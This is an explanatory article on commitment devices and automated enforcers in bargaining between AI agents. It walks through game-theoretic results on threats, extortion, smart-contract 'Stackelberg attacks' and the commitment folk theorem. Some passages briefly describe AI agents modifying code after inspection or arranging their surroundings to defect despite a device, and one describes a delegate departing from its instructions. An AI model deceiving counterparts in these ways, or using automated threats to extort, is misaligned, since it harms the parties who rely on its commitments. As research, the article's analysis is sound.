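# Commitment devices and delegation to automated enforcers in bargaining between AI agents

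## Threats, promises and the devices that back them

Bargaining often fails because neither side can rely on what the other says it will do later. A supplier might promise to deliver once it has been paid, or a union might threaten a strike that would cost its own members a month's pay. The other side has to guess whether the supplier or union will still want to follow through when the time comes. A commitment device is anything that removes a player's later options, or makes them worse for the player, so that others can rely on what the player will do. One kind is an automated enforcer, a machine or program that carries out a fixed threat, penalty or reward when a stated condition holds, without a new decision by its principal (the person, organisation or AI agent it acts for).

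Software agents built on large language models now act for people and firms, and they meet other agents doing the same. Their promises to each other are what game theorists call cheap talk, because they can be broken without penalty. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) gives a reason specific to such agents: someone can start or terminate them at will, so they may have no stable reputation to lose. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that courts do not generally treat an AI agent as a legal person that must answer for a breach, and that although the people behind it may be liable, compensation cannot undo every harm. These problems have led to interest in enforcement that works whether or not the agent is willing to comply.

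### Two games

In the first game, the prisoner's dilemma, A and B each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. B is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each, though both would prefer to cooperate and get 3 each.

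Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, defines a Nash equilibrium as a prediction of everyone's strategy in which each player's strategy maximises its own expected payoff, given the strategies predicted for the others. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to defection and collect 5.

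The payoff of 1 is also each player's security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever moves the others make. A player who defects gets at least 1, and an opponent can hold it to 1 by defecting too. The players already know everything about the game, so, as Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), better understanding or communication would not help them.

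The second game is a simplified ultimatum game. A has four units to divide and may offer B either 1 or 3, keeping the rest. B then accepts or rejects the offer, and if B rejects it, both get nothing.

B would like A to believe that it will reject an offer of 1. If A believes this, it expects to get 0 by offering 1 and 1 by offering 3, so it offers 3. This is a Nash equilibrium, because A does best by offering 3 given B's plan, and B loses nothing by planning to reject an offer that A doesn't make. B has four possible plans (accept both offers, only the 3, only the 1, or neither) and A has two possible offers. Three of the eight combinations are Nash equilibria. In the other two equilibria, A offers 1 and B accepts.

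Game theorists choose among these equilibria by requiring subgame perfection. A Nash equilibrium is subgame-perfect if every threat in it would be worth carrying out if the other side defied it. The usual way to find one is backward induction, which means working out the last decision first and then stepping back to earlier ones. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance* applies this method to the ultimatum game. B decides last and, if offered 1, gets 1 by accepting or 0 by rejecting, so B accepts. A foresees this and offers 1. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, B would accept either offer, and A gets three units and B gets one.

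B's threat to reject 1 is therefore not credible. B would lose a unit by carrying it out and gain nothing in return, because the game would be over. Rejection would hurt A more than B, but B has no way to make A believe it will reject. B's security level is 1, since B can always accept, while A's is 0, since B can reject any offer.

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning to be imperfect*, observe that experiments have refuted the subgame-perfect prediction in the ultimatum game too often for the data to be in doubt. They explain that players learn by a noisy process and that responders are noisier than proposers, which can lead play to a Nash equilibrium that is not subgame-perfect. Subgame perfection therefore does not reliably predict laboratory behaviour, but it is still the right test of whether a player who calculates would carry out a threat. A commitment device changes the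 game so that the threat passes this test.

### Which words need backing

Some conditional statements need no device to back them. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) reserves the word "threat" for a declaration that the speaker will do something they would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. He suggests calling the declaration a "warning" if the speaker would want to do it anyway.

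In the prisoner's dilemma, "if you defect, I will defect" is only a warning, since a player facing defection prefers 1 to 0. The promise "if you cooperate, I will cooperate" is hard to believe, because keeping it means taking 3 when 5 is available. In the ultimatum game, B lacks a believable threat, because carrying it out would mean taking 0 when 1 is available.

Dafoe and colleagues note that a single credible promise can remove the dilemma. If one player binds itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other player gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The promise has to be conditional, because if a player were bound to cooperate regardless, the other could defect and get 5, leaving it with 0.

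Promises and threats also differ in who should be able to cancel them. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) treats a promise as a commitment to the other party, who may release the promiser from it. His example is the corporation's legal "right" to be sued, since a firm that nobody can sue will struggle to borrow money. The target of a threat must not be able to cancel it, because they would do so at once.

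### Winning by losing an option

Schelling's central claim was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book on game theory, and that he kept seeing examples of it during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

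In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000, and the seller knows what it is worth to him. Insisting on $16,000 doesn't work, because the seller knows the buyer would pay more in the end. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000, so he would walk away. He only has to show the seller the bet to get the house for $16,000, because the bet makes him worse off at any higher price.

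In Schelling's account, the trick works only if the seller sees the bet and has not already committed himself to $19,000. The third party must also be out of the seller's reach, or the seller can pay for the buyer's release, which is a form of renegotiation. If these conditions hold, the seller has what lawyers call the last clear chance to avoid a loss for both, and he can take it only by accepting the buyer's terms.

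Delegation is one way to meet the conditions. Schelling observed that a bargaining agent may carry instructions that are visibly difficult or impossible to change, or may have different incentives from the principal. For example, a purchaser whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months cannot offer more. In settling a car accident out of court, an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private citizen can, because the insurer has a reputation to protect for future accidents.

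*The Strategy of Conflict* illustrates the second idea with a small game in which Column moves first and Row replies. If Row chooses its own best reply, Column picks the option that leaves Row with 1. If Row instead surrenders the reply to a third party whose payoffs favour the same reply whatever Column does, Column's best choice changes and Row gets 5. Even if Row has to pay the third party's reward of 2 out of its winnings, it keeps 3. Schelling specifies that the surrender must be *irreversible*. If Row could take the reply back, it would want to do so after Column made its original choice, and Column, knowing this, would make that choice. The same book mentions the use of "thugs and sadists" to collect extortion payments, because their known tastes make it believable that they would carry out a response their employer would shrink from.

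This line of thought changed game theory. According to Myerson, most work in the 1950s dealt with what groups of players could guarantee themselves by cooperating. In 1964, Reinhard Selten noted that Schelling had raised questions about commitment that the cooperative approach had assumed away. Selten went on to develop equilibrium concepts for games with sequential moves.

### What counts as an automated enforcer

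Much of what Schelling asked of a good threat carries over to machines. An automated enforcer has five properties:

1. It has a trigger, a condition fixed in advance and tied to something observable. Schelling wanted threats attached to overt acts, because a vague limit gives both sides a shared interest, once deterrence has failed, in agreeing that nobody crossed it.
2. It has a consequence, also fixed in advance.
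3. The other side can see both before it chooses.
4. It resists recall. The principal cannot withdraw, disable or replace it, or can do so only at a cost greater than the gain.
5. It operates independently of the principal's later wishes. Nothing waits for the principal's signature at the moment of execution.

The fourth and fifth properties are easy to confuse. A penalty that triggers automatically but can be switched off lacks resistance to recall, while one that nobody can dismantle but that needs the principal's approval each time lacks independence. B's commitment in the ultimatum game fails if either property is missing, because B will want to accept the 1 once A has offered it.

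Five familiar arrangements show how demanding the definition is.

| | Trigger | Fixed consequence | Visible | Resists recall | Independent of later wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt bridge | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Hired thug | loose | roughly | often | no | mostly |
| Posted deposit | yes | yes | yes | depends on the holder | no |
| Manager paid for market share | no | no | if the pay deal is public | no | partly |
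| Sub-agent with auditable instructions | yes | yes | yes, at the time of audit | no | doubtful |

The burnt bridge is the purest commitment of the five, but it lacks a trigger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes how Cortez burned his ships on landing in Mexico so that his outnumbered soldiers could not reason their way into a retreat. The fire removed that option for good, whatever the enemy did next. Dafoe and colleagues call such a device hard because it removes actions, whereas a soft device changes the incentives for taking them. A burnt bridge can support an unconditional commitment such as "I will fight", but not a conditional one such as "I will cooperate if you do."

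A hired thug can respond to conditions, such as whether the victim pays, and his own motives make him fairly indifferent to his employer's second thoughts. But the employer can still call him off by telephone. He also judges for himself whether the victim has paid enough, so the threat is less automatic than it seems.

A posted deposit can make a threat credible, but it lacks independence because the party that made the threat must still carry it out. Suppose B places two units with an escrow agent and forfeits them if it accepts an offer of 1. Accepting would then leave B at minus 1 and rejecting would leave it at 0, so its threat to reject is credible. But B can still accept and lose the deposit if it misjudges, panics or turns out to value the deal at more than the deposit. Even if the forfeiture is fully automatic, it only raises the price of accepting, and B still decides whether to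 reject.

Economists have studied the manager paid for market share as a case of strategic delegation, in which a principal gains by appointing someone who wants something different. A manager whose job is to keep the company in the market will respond to a rival's entry more aggressively than an owner who cares about profits. The pay deal changes the manager's motives but sets no trigger or fixed consequence, so the manager decides afresh each time how to respond. The arrangement is also only weakly resistant to recall, because the owner can rewrite the deal.

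Suppose an AI agent starts a second agent, instructs it to reject 1 and accept 3, and lets A inspect the instructions. This looks closest to what B needs, but the parent can still terminate the sub-agent and start another with softer instructions. *Conditional Recall* (2025) names a related problem for schemes in which agents commit to code and inspect each other's programs: somebody may modify the code after the inspection. The sub-agent also may not be independent. Its instructions are evidence of what it ought to do, but a language model trained to be helpful to its principal might depart from them when the principal changes its mind. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* demands enforcement that does not rest on an agent's alignment or willingness, and that demand applies to delegates as much as to the agents that appoint them.

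Dafoe and colleagues thought that one-sided conditional commitments were typically much harder to construct than unconditional ones, probably because they bind a player to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. They also listed technologies that might change this, including trusted hardware and smart contracts (blockchain programs that hold assets and release them by fixed rules). Both let a principal delegate commitments that depend on events in the world to a device or program rather than a person.

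### Leskelä's taxonomy

Automated enforcement is one of several ways AI systems might make their threats and promises credible. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä surveys these options for futures in which several advanced systems coexist and none dominates. She looks for approaches that can express a wide range of commitments, work across different AI designs, and use fewer resources than they save, but finds none that clearly meets all three criteria.

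Leskelä's first family of devices is mutual transparency, in which agents read each other's workings. An example is program equilibrium, where players submit programs that can read one another before acting. Leskelä doubts that systems produced by large-scale training will be legible enough for this. Even a legible agent could have altered something in its surroundings before letting others inspect it.

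Two other approaches use third parties to verify commitments. Agents might jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them, solely to check whether commitments are sincere. The expense could be prohibitive, and it is not clear how large the gap in power must be. Humans, with some 86 billion neurons, still mostly fail to understand the 302-neuron wiring of a roundworm. A cheaper approach relies on networks. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they share a history, then A and C can verify an agreement through B. She concedes that putting this sketch into practice looks doubtful.

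The fourth family is automated mechanisms, simple enough that an outsider can see exactly what they will do. The Soviet Union's presumed system for automatic nuclear retaliation is an example, but by her account Soviet policy was not to mention it much to outsiders, so it would lack the third property of an enforcer. Simple devices handle unforeseen events badly, and a clever agent may arrange matters so that it can defect despite the device. Strategic delegation, the fifth family, is more flexible, but a delegate as complex as its principal is no easier to understand. As one remedy, she suggests training a delegate for a single negotiation while the other side watches. The last family is repeated dealings and punishment, which reward honesty while stakes are low but are a poor guide to conduct when the stakes are high enough to end the relationship.

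Her most consequential conclusion is that threats and cooperation may need different devices. Most ways of proving one's intentions require some effort from the other side, and the target of extortion has no reason to make that effort. A kidnapper cannot hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. She thinks simple automatic devices are the exception. They suit destructive threats well but may be unable to represent a complicated voluntary trade.

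If that is right, there is less reason to hope that automated enforcers will mainly serve cooperation, and Schelling gives a reason to think the victim's protection is weaker than it sounds. He agreed that a person who cannot receive messages may deter a threat, but being unreachable or disbelieving helps only before the other side commits. Once nobody can withdraw the threat, missing the message does no good. A machine set to run regardless can do damage whether or not its target is paying attention.

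The promise missing from the prisoner's dilemma, to cooperate if the other player does and defect otherwise, is about as simple as a contract can be. Complexity is therefore no obstacle, and a binding device could raise both players' payoffs from 1 to 3. In the ultimatum game, the same kind of device, set to reject any offer of 1, would move two units from A to B. The total stays at four unless A doesn't see the device or has already bound itself to offer 1, in which case both get nothing. These examples leave open whether irrevocable delegation secures cooperation or mostly rewards whoever delegates first.

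## What one side gains from an automated threat

Suppose that B, who responds to the offer in the ultimatum game, has an automated enforcer and A has none. A can see the enforcer, and B cannot call it off. The enforcer is set to reject an offer of 1 and accept an offer of 3, which gives B the believable threat it lacked. A offers 3 and keeps 1, so the enforcer never has to reject anything.

A still gets more than its security level of 0, but only because the rules allow two offers. If A could divide the four units into any amounts, B could set the enforcer to reject any offer below 3.9, and A would do best to offer 3.9 and keep 0.1. B could not push A below 0, because the worst the enforcer can do is reject the offer, which B could already do itself.

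### Promises and rules in the prisoner's dilemma

Now suppose A has the enforcer in the prisoner's dilemma. If A binds itself to cooperate unconditionally, B defects and A gets 0. If A binds itself to defect, it gets 1, the same as it would without an enforcer.

A does better if B has to choose first and A's enforcer copies B's choice. B then cooperates, and both get 3. Without the enforcer, A would defect even after seeing B cooperate, so B would expect this and defect too.

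Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, call a rule of this kind a reaction function and note that A has only four in a game with two players and two moves: always cooperate, always defect, match B, or do the opposite of B. Doing the opposite would serve A badly, because B would defect and collect 5 while A cooperated. Matching is A's best rule. It is also "safe" in their sense, meaning that it guarantees A at least its security level, since A gets 3 if B cooperates and 1 if B defects.

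A Stackelberg leader commits to a single move, knowing that the follower will see it and make its own best reply. A reverse Stackelberg leader commits to a rule that gives its response to each move the follower might make. Both are named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 modelled two firms, one of them dominant enough to commit first. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*, describe the reverse leader as announcing a mapping from the follower's decisions to its own, and suggest this approach for road tolls and electricity prices. *On decentralized computation of the leader's strategy in bi-level games* (2024) represents a Stackelberg leader's strategy as a fixed vector and a reverse leader's as a function.

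A gets 1 as a Stackelberg leader and 3 as a reverse leader. A reverse leader can never do worse than a Stackelberg leader, because its rule can prescribe the same move whatever the follower does. But no rule gets A the payoff of 5, because A would have to defect while B cooperated. That would leave B with 0, and B can always get at least 1 by defecting. *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers* (2014) describes what a reverse leader can achieve in terms of the payoff the follower can guarantee itself, which here is 1.

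### A fine that falls on one player

A can get past this limit if its enforcer can impose fines. Suppose both players again choose at the same time, and the enforcer destroys 1.5 units of B's money if B defects but does nothing if A defects.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 3.5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, −0.5 |

A still does better by defecting, whatever B does. B knows this, so it expects 0 from cooperating and −0.5 from defecting, and it cooperates. A then gets 5. Any fine above 1 has this effect, but if the fine were below 1, B would defect and pay it.

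A uses this enforcer to extort B, by creating a harm and then sparing B from it in return for cooperation. The enforcer punishes defection, so B cooperates, and the players' combined payoff rises from 2 to 5. But B would have had 1 without the enforcer.

B has ended up below its security level in the original game. A matching rule cannot push B below that level, because it only selects among moves A already had. A fine can, because it changes the payoffs of B's moves, and B's possible loss is then limited by how much damage the enforcer can do. With a fine of 10, A could demand that B cooperate and also hand over 8 units. B would comply and end up with −8, since defecting would leave it with −9.

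To carry out such a threat, A's enforcer needs control over something B values. B is unlikely to volunteer a deposit for this purpose (a later section covers fines that bind both players), so A has to gain that control without B's consent, as ransomware does. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, use ransomware as an everyday example of commitment as a weapon. The program typically encrypts the victim's files and demands payment, and a victim who values the files and believes the attacker will restore them pays.

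The original security level offers little protection if the game already contains a terrible move. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, describe a game in which one player has a coin and can keep it or give it away. The other player can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the owner keeps the coin, because nobody would destroy the world over it. If the other player can commit to annihilation unless it receives the coin, the owner hands it over. The owner's security level was already 0 because annihilation was a possible move, so the threat doesn't push the owner below that level. Whether a harm counts as new depends on which moves one includes in the original game.

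### Contracts that cut branches from the game

These small games are easy to solve by hand. In *Game theory on the blockchain*, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) offer a general model of games in which players can deploy smart contracts to act for them. They represent a game as a tree, where one player chooses at each branching point and each ending has a payoff for every player. Deploying a contract is an extra move before the rest of the game.

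A player could write infinitely many programs, but the other players care only about which moves a program leaves open to its owner. The model therefore treats every program as a *cut*, which removes some of the owner's branches from the game tree. A cut must leave at least one way to play the game to an end, and it must treat two situations the same if the owner cannot tell them apart. To solve the game, one lists every possible cut as an option for the owner, attaches the remaining game to each, and applies backward induction to the enlarged tree.

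In the ultimatum game, B decides at two points, after an offer of 1 and after an offer of 3. At each point B can keep both replies, only acceptance or only rejection, so there are nine possible cuts. Six leave B able to accept 1, so A offers 1 and B gets 1. One removes acceptance at both points, and B gets nothing. The other two remove acceptance of 1 but keep acceptance of 3, and B gets 3.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that giving one player a contract produces the Stackelberg equilibrium with that player as leader. They also prove that giving both players in a two-player game a contract, one after the other, produces the reverse Stackelberg equilibrium with the first to deploy as leader, because the first contract can depend on the terms of the second.

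The prisoner's dilemma shows why the second contract matters. If the players choose at the same time, A cannot see B's move, so A's contract alone can only fix a move in advance. If B can deploy a contract too, A's contract can read it and cooperate only if B has cut away its own option to defect. B does so, and both get 3. (If B moves first and A sees the move, A's contract is enough by itself.)

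The best contract quickly becomes hard to compute, because even one contract makes the enlarged tree exponentially bigger than the original. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a faster method for two contracts in games where every player sees all earlier moves. It works backward from the endings and lists the outcomes the first player can induce. An outcome stays on the list if the first player can threaten the second with something worse. In the ultimatum game with B committing first, both divisions of the four units pass this test. A rejection fails because B cannot threaten A with anything worse than 0. B could still force a rejection by committing to reject every offer, but the test excludes this outcome because it relies on the assumption that no player is ever indifferent between two endings.

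| Contracts | Players see all earlier moves | Difficulty of finding the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | yes | at most proportional to tree size times number of endings |
| Three | yes | in NP, and conjectured to be NP-complete |
| No fixed limit | yes | PSPACE-hard |
| One, with three players | no | NP-complete |
| *k*, with *k* + 2 players | no | hard for the *k*-th level of the polynomial hierarchy |

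Nobody knows a quick way to solve NP-complete problems in general, although a proposed solution is quick to check. PSPACE-hard problems are thought to be harder still. The difficulty increases because the first player has to work out, for each contract it might deploy, how the second player would respond, how the third would respond to that, and so on.

The hardness results offer little reassurance, because they concern the worst cases and the best possible contract, whereas an extorter needs only one threat that works. Bargaining between two parties who can see each other's moves falls in the easy first row. The model also makes the optimistic assumption that nobody can revoke the contracts, which a later section examines.

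### Games that survive commitment and games that don't

Designers of markets and payment systems usually predict how people will behave by assuming that nobody can commit in advance. Landis and Schwartzbach ask when those predictions still hold if people can commit. They call a game *Stackelberg resilient* if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when all the players can commit, in any order. If a game isn't resilient, some player has a *Stackelberg attack*, a commitment that improves their own payoff or worsens someone else's. Landis and Schwartzbach also prove that a game resilient with a given number of committing players stays resilient with fewer.

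They test this on two escrow mechanisms, which hold a buyer's payment while a sale goes through. In the first, designed by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of a file, and each side posts a deposit. After the seller delivers the file, the buyer accepts or disputes it. If the buyer disputes a file that matches the fingerprint, the seller still gets paid and the buyer loses the deposit. If the file doesn't match, the buyer gets both the payment and the deposit back.

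A file is worth 15 to the buyer, its price is 10 and the deposit is 3. In an honest sale the buyer gains 5. But suppose the seller commits first to sending the wrong file unless the buyer binds itself to dispute the right one. If the buyer refuses, it gets its money back and gains nothing. If it obeys, it gets the file, pays 10 and forfeits the deposit, for a gain of 2. The buyer therefore obeys and falsely disputes a correct delivery.

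The threat works only because the buyer can commit. A buyer who could not commit would accept the right file when it arrived, and the seller would know that the demand was pointless. Landis and Schwartzbach find that the mechanism is safe if only one side can commit, or if the buyer commits first. In this example, a deposit above 5 would make obeying worse than refusing, but in the full mechanism the parties can also submit garbage, which lets the seller make the threat work whatever the size of the deposit.

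However, the seller gains nothing from this attack, because it receives the same payment whether or not the buyer disputes. The result assumes that players are "weakly malicious", meaning that they prefer the outcome that is worse for others when their own payoff is the same either way. The example is better evidence that a mechanism can have a hidden weakness than that sellers would exploit this one.

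The second mechanism, by Schwartzbach, is resilient. If the buyer disputes, the seller can counter by posting its own deposit, and an outside judge decides who was honest. The judge sometimes errs, so a seller who forced a false dispute would risk losing a case it ought to win, which removes the motive for the attack. The conditions on the deposits also make the seller's threat too weak to change the buyer's behavior.

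In other settings the attacker can gain a lot. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) considers auctions of identical items, such as transaction slots in the next block of a blockchain. Suppose there are two slots and three bidders, who value a slot at 4, 7 and 10, and everyone knows these values. In an ordinary auction the two higher bidders each pay just over 4.

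If bidder 3 can commit first, it offers to bid only slightly more than the others, provided they both bind themselves to bid almost nothing. Otherwise it will bid just over 4 as usual. If they accept, bidder 3 gets one slot almost free, and the other two enter a lottery for the second. Bidder 2 prefers this because an even chance of a free slot is worth 3.5 to it, more than a certain gain of 3.

If Bidder 1 goes first, it can do something similar by threatening to bid just over 7. Carrying this out would mean paying 7 for something it values at 4, so nobody would believe the threat without a commitment.

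| | Ordinary auction | Bidder 3 commits first | Bidder 1 commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Bidder 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Bidder 3 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Seller | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 15.5 | 12.5 |

When bidder 3 leads, every bidder gains at the seller's expense, which makes this a kind of automatic cartel. If bidder 1 leads instead, bidder 3 loses along with the seller. Total value falls in both cases because slots sometimes go to bidders who value them less.

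The attack depends on the bidders' valuations being fairly close together. Landis and Schwartzbach show that it works with overwhelming probability in large auctions when valuations are uniformly distributed and bidders outnumber slots by less than about 53%. They add that such attacks may help predict how advanced AI systems with internet access would behave.

On a decentralised exchange, where people swap cryptocurrencies through smart contracts, miners choose which trades go into each block and in what order. They can profit by placing their own trades before and after a customer's, which moves the price against the customer. In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2024) compare the miners to popsicle vendors along a one-way boardwalk. A popsicle is worth 1 to the customer at the first stall, and the customer's gain is multiplied by a factor *d*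 for each further stall they wait.

Without commitments, competition protects the customer. When *d* is 0.9, the second vendor is willing to sell for nothing, so the first can charge only 0.1 and the customer keeps 0.9.

With commitments, the first vendor can deploy a contract that gives its popsicles away if any other vendor commits to a price other than 1. A rival who undercuts that price sells nothing, because the customer takes a free popsicle from the first vendor. The other vendors therefore charge 1, and the customer, with no cheaper option left, commits to paying the first vendor 1. The customer's gain falls from 0.9 to 0, which is its security level, since all the vendors could have charged 1 from the start.

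The rivals also earn nothing whether they comply or not, so they have no incentive either way. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that the first vendor could give them a reason to comply by paying a small bribe to one of them, chosen at random. They do not think anyone could deploy the attack today, partly because most blockchains support too few instructions, and they present it as a warning about future systems.

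### Who commits first

All of these attacks depend on the attacker committing before the victim does. In the ultimatum game, A could use its own enforcer to rule out offering 3. If A does this first, B's best response is to accept 1, and B would only lose a unit by using a machine that rejects 1. Whichever player commits first gets the three units. Similarly, the bet made by Schelling's house buyer was useless against a seller who had already bound himself to a higher price.

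Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach note that deploying first is never a disadvantage, because the first player can always deploy an empty contract. How much going first helps depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader limited to the game's own moves can get at most 3, which it does by letting the follower get 3 too, so the order makes no difference. On a blockchain, the order depends on the protocol the network uses to agree on new blocks, and Landis and Schwartzbach treat it as random. They say bidders could defeat the auction attack by committing to ignore the threat, but only if enough of them did so before the attacker deployed its contract.

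Britain's letters of last resort show how a late commitment can backfire. Each new prime minister writes secret orders telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate deters an enemy that knows about it. But Landis and Schwartzbach imagine an enemy that can read the letters and has already committed to attack if they order retaliation. The prime minister must then choose between provoking a strike and leaving the country undefended. If Britain had committed first, it could have promised restraint in return for the same promise from its enemies, and threatened a pre-emptive attack if they refused.

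A third party that can only commit late can't protect the target either. In another of their examples, an extorter threatens to steer the game to a point where the target's ally makes the final choice. Without a commitment, the ally would choose an outcome that is terrible for the target, so the target gives in. If the ally can commit before the extorter, it can bind itself to a milder outcome that is worse for the ally, and the threat fails. If the ally commits last, the others have already fixed their plans, so binding itself would only force it to make a choice it would regret. The target knows the ally won't do that, so it gives in.

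## Mutual conditional commitments in a one-shot game

In most of the cases so far, one player committed first and the other adapted. Suppose instead that A and B appoint enforcers at the same time, for a game they will play once, and each wants its enforcer's move to depend on the other's move. A's best rule in the prisoner's dilemma was to match B's move, but that relied on B choosing first. If both enforcers match, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each fit both rules. If one matches and the other does the opposite, no pair of moves fits both rules.

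### Two shops that undercut each other

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the problem with an example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices keeps both promises, because each shop's price would have to be $50 below the other's.

Howard's theory of metagames (1971) was an earlier attempt to avoid such circles. It used an infinite series of levels, in which players chose moves at the first level, rules for responding to moves at the second, rules for responding to those rules at the third, and so on. The theory was rarely applied, perhaps because it was so complex.

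Kalai and colleagues have a simpler solution, which lets a device respond to the device the opponent has chosen but not to the move that device ends up making. In the newspaper example, each advertisement contains a posted price and a rule for responding to the other shop's *posted* price. If both shops post $500 and promise to charge $50 less than the other's posted price, both sell at $450. The newspaper has to reject any advertisement that doesn't set a definite price in response to every other advertisement it prints.

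Formally, each player has a set of devices, and a response function assigns a pair of moves to every pair of devices. Choosing a device is then an ordinary game, and the circularity disappears because every cell of its payoff table has exactly one entry.

### Flexible and tough lawyers

Their main example is a divorce in which each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can appear alone or hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer, and are aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types. With the payoffs used so far, and A's payoff first, the game of choosing representation looks like this:

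| | B: flexible lawyer | B: tough lawyer | B: alone, cooperates | B: alone, defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flexible lawyer | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A: tough lawyer | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A: alone, cooperates | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A: alone, defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B hires a flexible lawyer, A gets 3 by doing the same, 1 by hiring a tough lawyer or defecting alone, and 0 by cooperating alone. B faces the same choice, so two flexible lawyers are a Nash equilibrium. In the other three columns, a flexible lawyer also gets A at least as much as any other choice. The threat that sustains this equilibrium resembles tit for tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move in a repeated game. But here, if one spouse switches to a tough lawyer, the other's flexible lawyer turns aggressive in the same round.

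A flexible lawyer is deliberately aggressive even towards a spouse who comes alone and intends to cooperate. A spouse who makes no commitment keeps their intended move private, so the lawyer cannot know what it is.

### The commitment folk theorem

Under a folk theorem, any feasible payoffs that give each player at least its security level can be sustained in equilibrium. The best-known folk theorems concern repeated games, where the threat of future punishment sustains these payoffs, but Kalai and colleagues prove one for games played once.

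A *correlated strategy* is any probability distribution over the cells of a game's payoff table. It is *individually rational* if each player's expected payoff is at least its security level, which here means the lowest expected payoff the other player can hold it to by randomizing over moves. The theorem is that every finite two-player game has a voluntary set of devices for which the game of choosing devices has a Nash equilibrium matching the expected payoffs of any given individually rational correlated strategy. The same set of devices works for all such strategies, though the players may have to choose their devices at random in equilibrium.

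For commitment to be voluntary, a player must have, for each move in the original game, a neutral device that makes that move whatever the opponent has chosen. The opponent's devices must also treat all of the player's neutral devices alike, so that they cannot react to the move an uncommitted player plans to make. The last two rows and columns of the lawyers' table meet these conditions. Without these conditions, a designer could trivially arrange cooperation by offering each player a single device that cooperates.

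The theorem covers a wide range of outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma. Both players can get 3. But A can also get 4⅓ while B gets 1, if the devices produce mutual cooperation a third of the time and have A defect against a cooperating B the rest of the time. B has no reason to refuse, because it would also get 1 if it refused. When A committed alone to a matching rule, it could get at most 3.

### A lottery that neither side can rig

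Outcomes like that one need the two devices to coordinate their random choices. Kalai and colleagues explain the difficulty with a game they call fight-or-relinquish:

| | B fights | B relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| A fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| A relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player does better by fighting whatever the other does, so without commitment devices both fight and get 2. No single outcome gives both players more than 2. The fair and efficient result is an average of 5 each, which requires one player to fight and the other to relinquish, with even odds on who does which. They could take turns in a repeated game, but here they play only once. Tossing separate coins works poorly because sometimes both fight or both relinquish. If both randomize independently with the same odds, their best option is to fight with probability 5/8, which gives each an average of 3⅛.

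They could ask a mediator to toss one coin for both, but the theorem does without a mediator by using a *jointly controlled lottery*. Each player submits three things:

1. a plan, meaning the correlated strategy it wants to carry out, or a blank if it does not want to commit;
2. a number between 0 and 1;
3. a fallback move.

If the two plans are identical, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to pick a cell. If the plans differ or either is blank, each player makes its fallback move.

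Suppose the plan is that A fights and B relinquishes if the remainder is below 0.5, and the reverse otherwise. A submits 0.7 and B submits 0.6. The sum is 1.3, so the remainder is 0.3 and A gets 10. A could not have improved its chances by picking a different number, because as long as B picks uniformly at random, the remainder is uniformly random whatever A submits. The same is true for B. Submitting a different plan doesn't help either, because the opponent then falls back to fighting, and a player facing a fighter gets at most 2, compared with an expected 5 from following the plan.

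Agreeing to the lottery is in both players' interest, but the loser gets 0 and could get 2 by fighting after all. The result therefore depends entirely on devices that the loser cannot withdraw.

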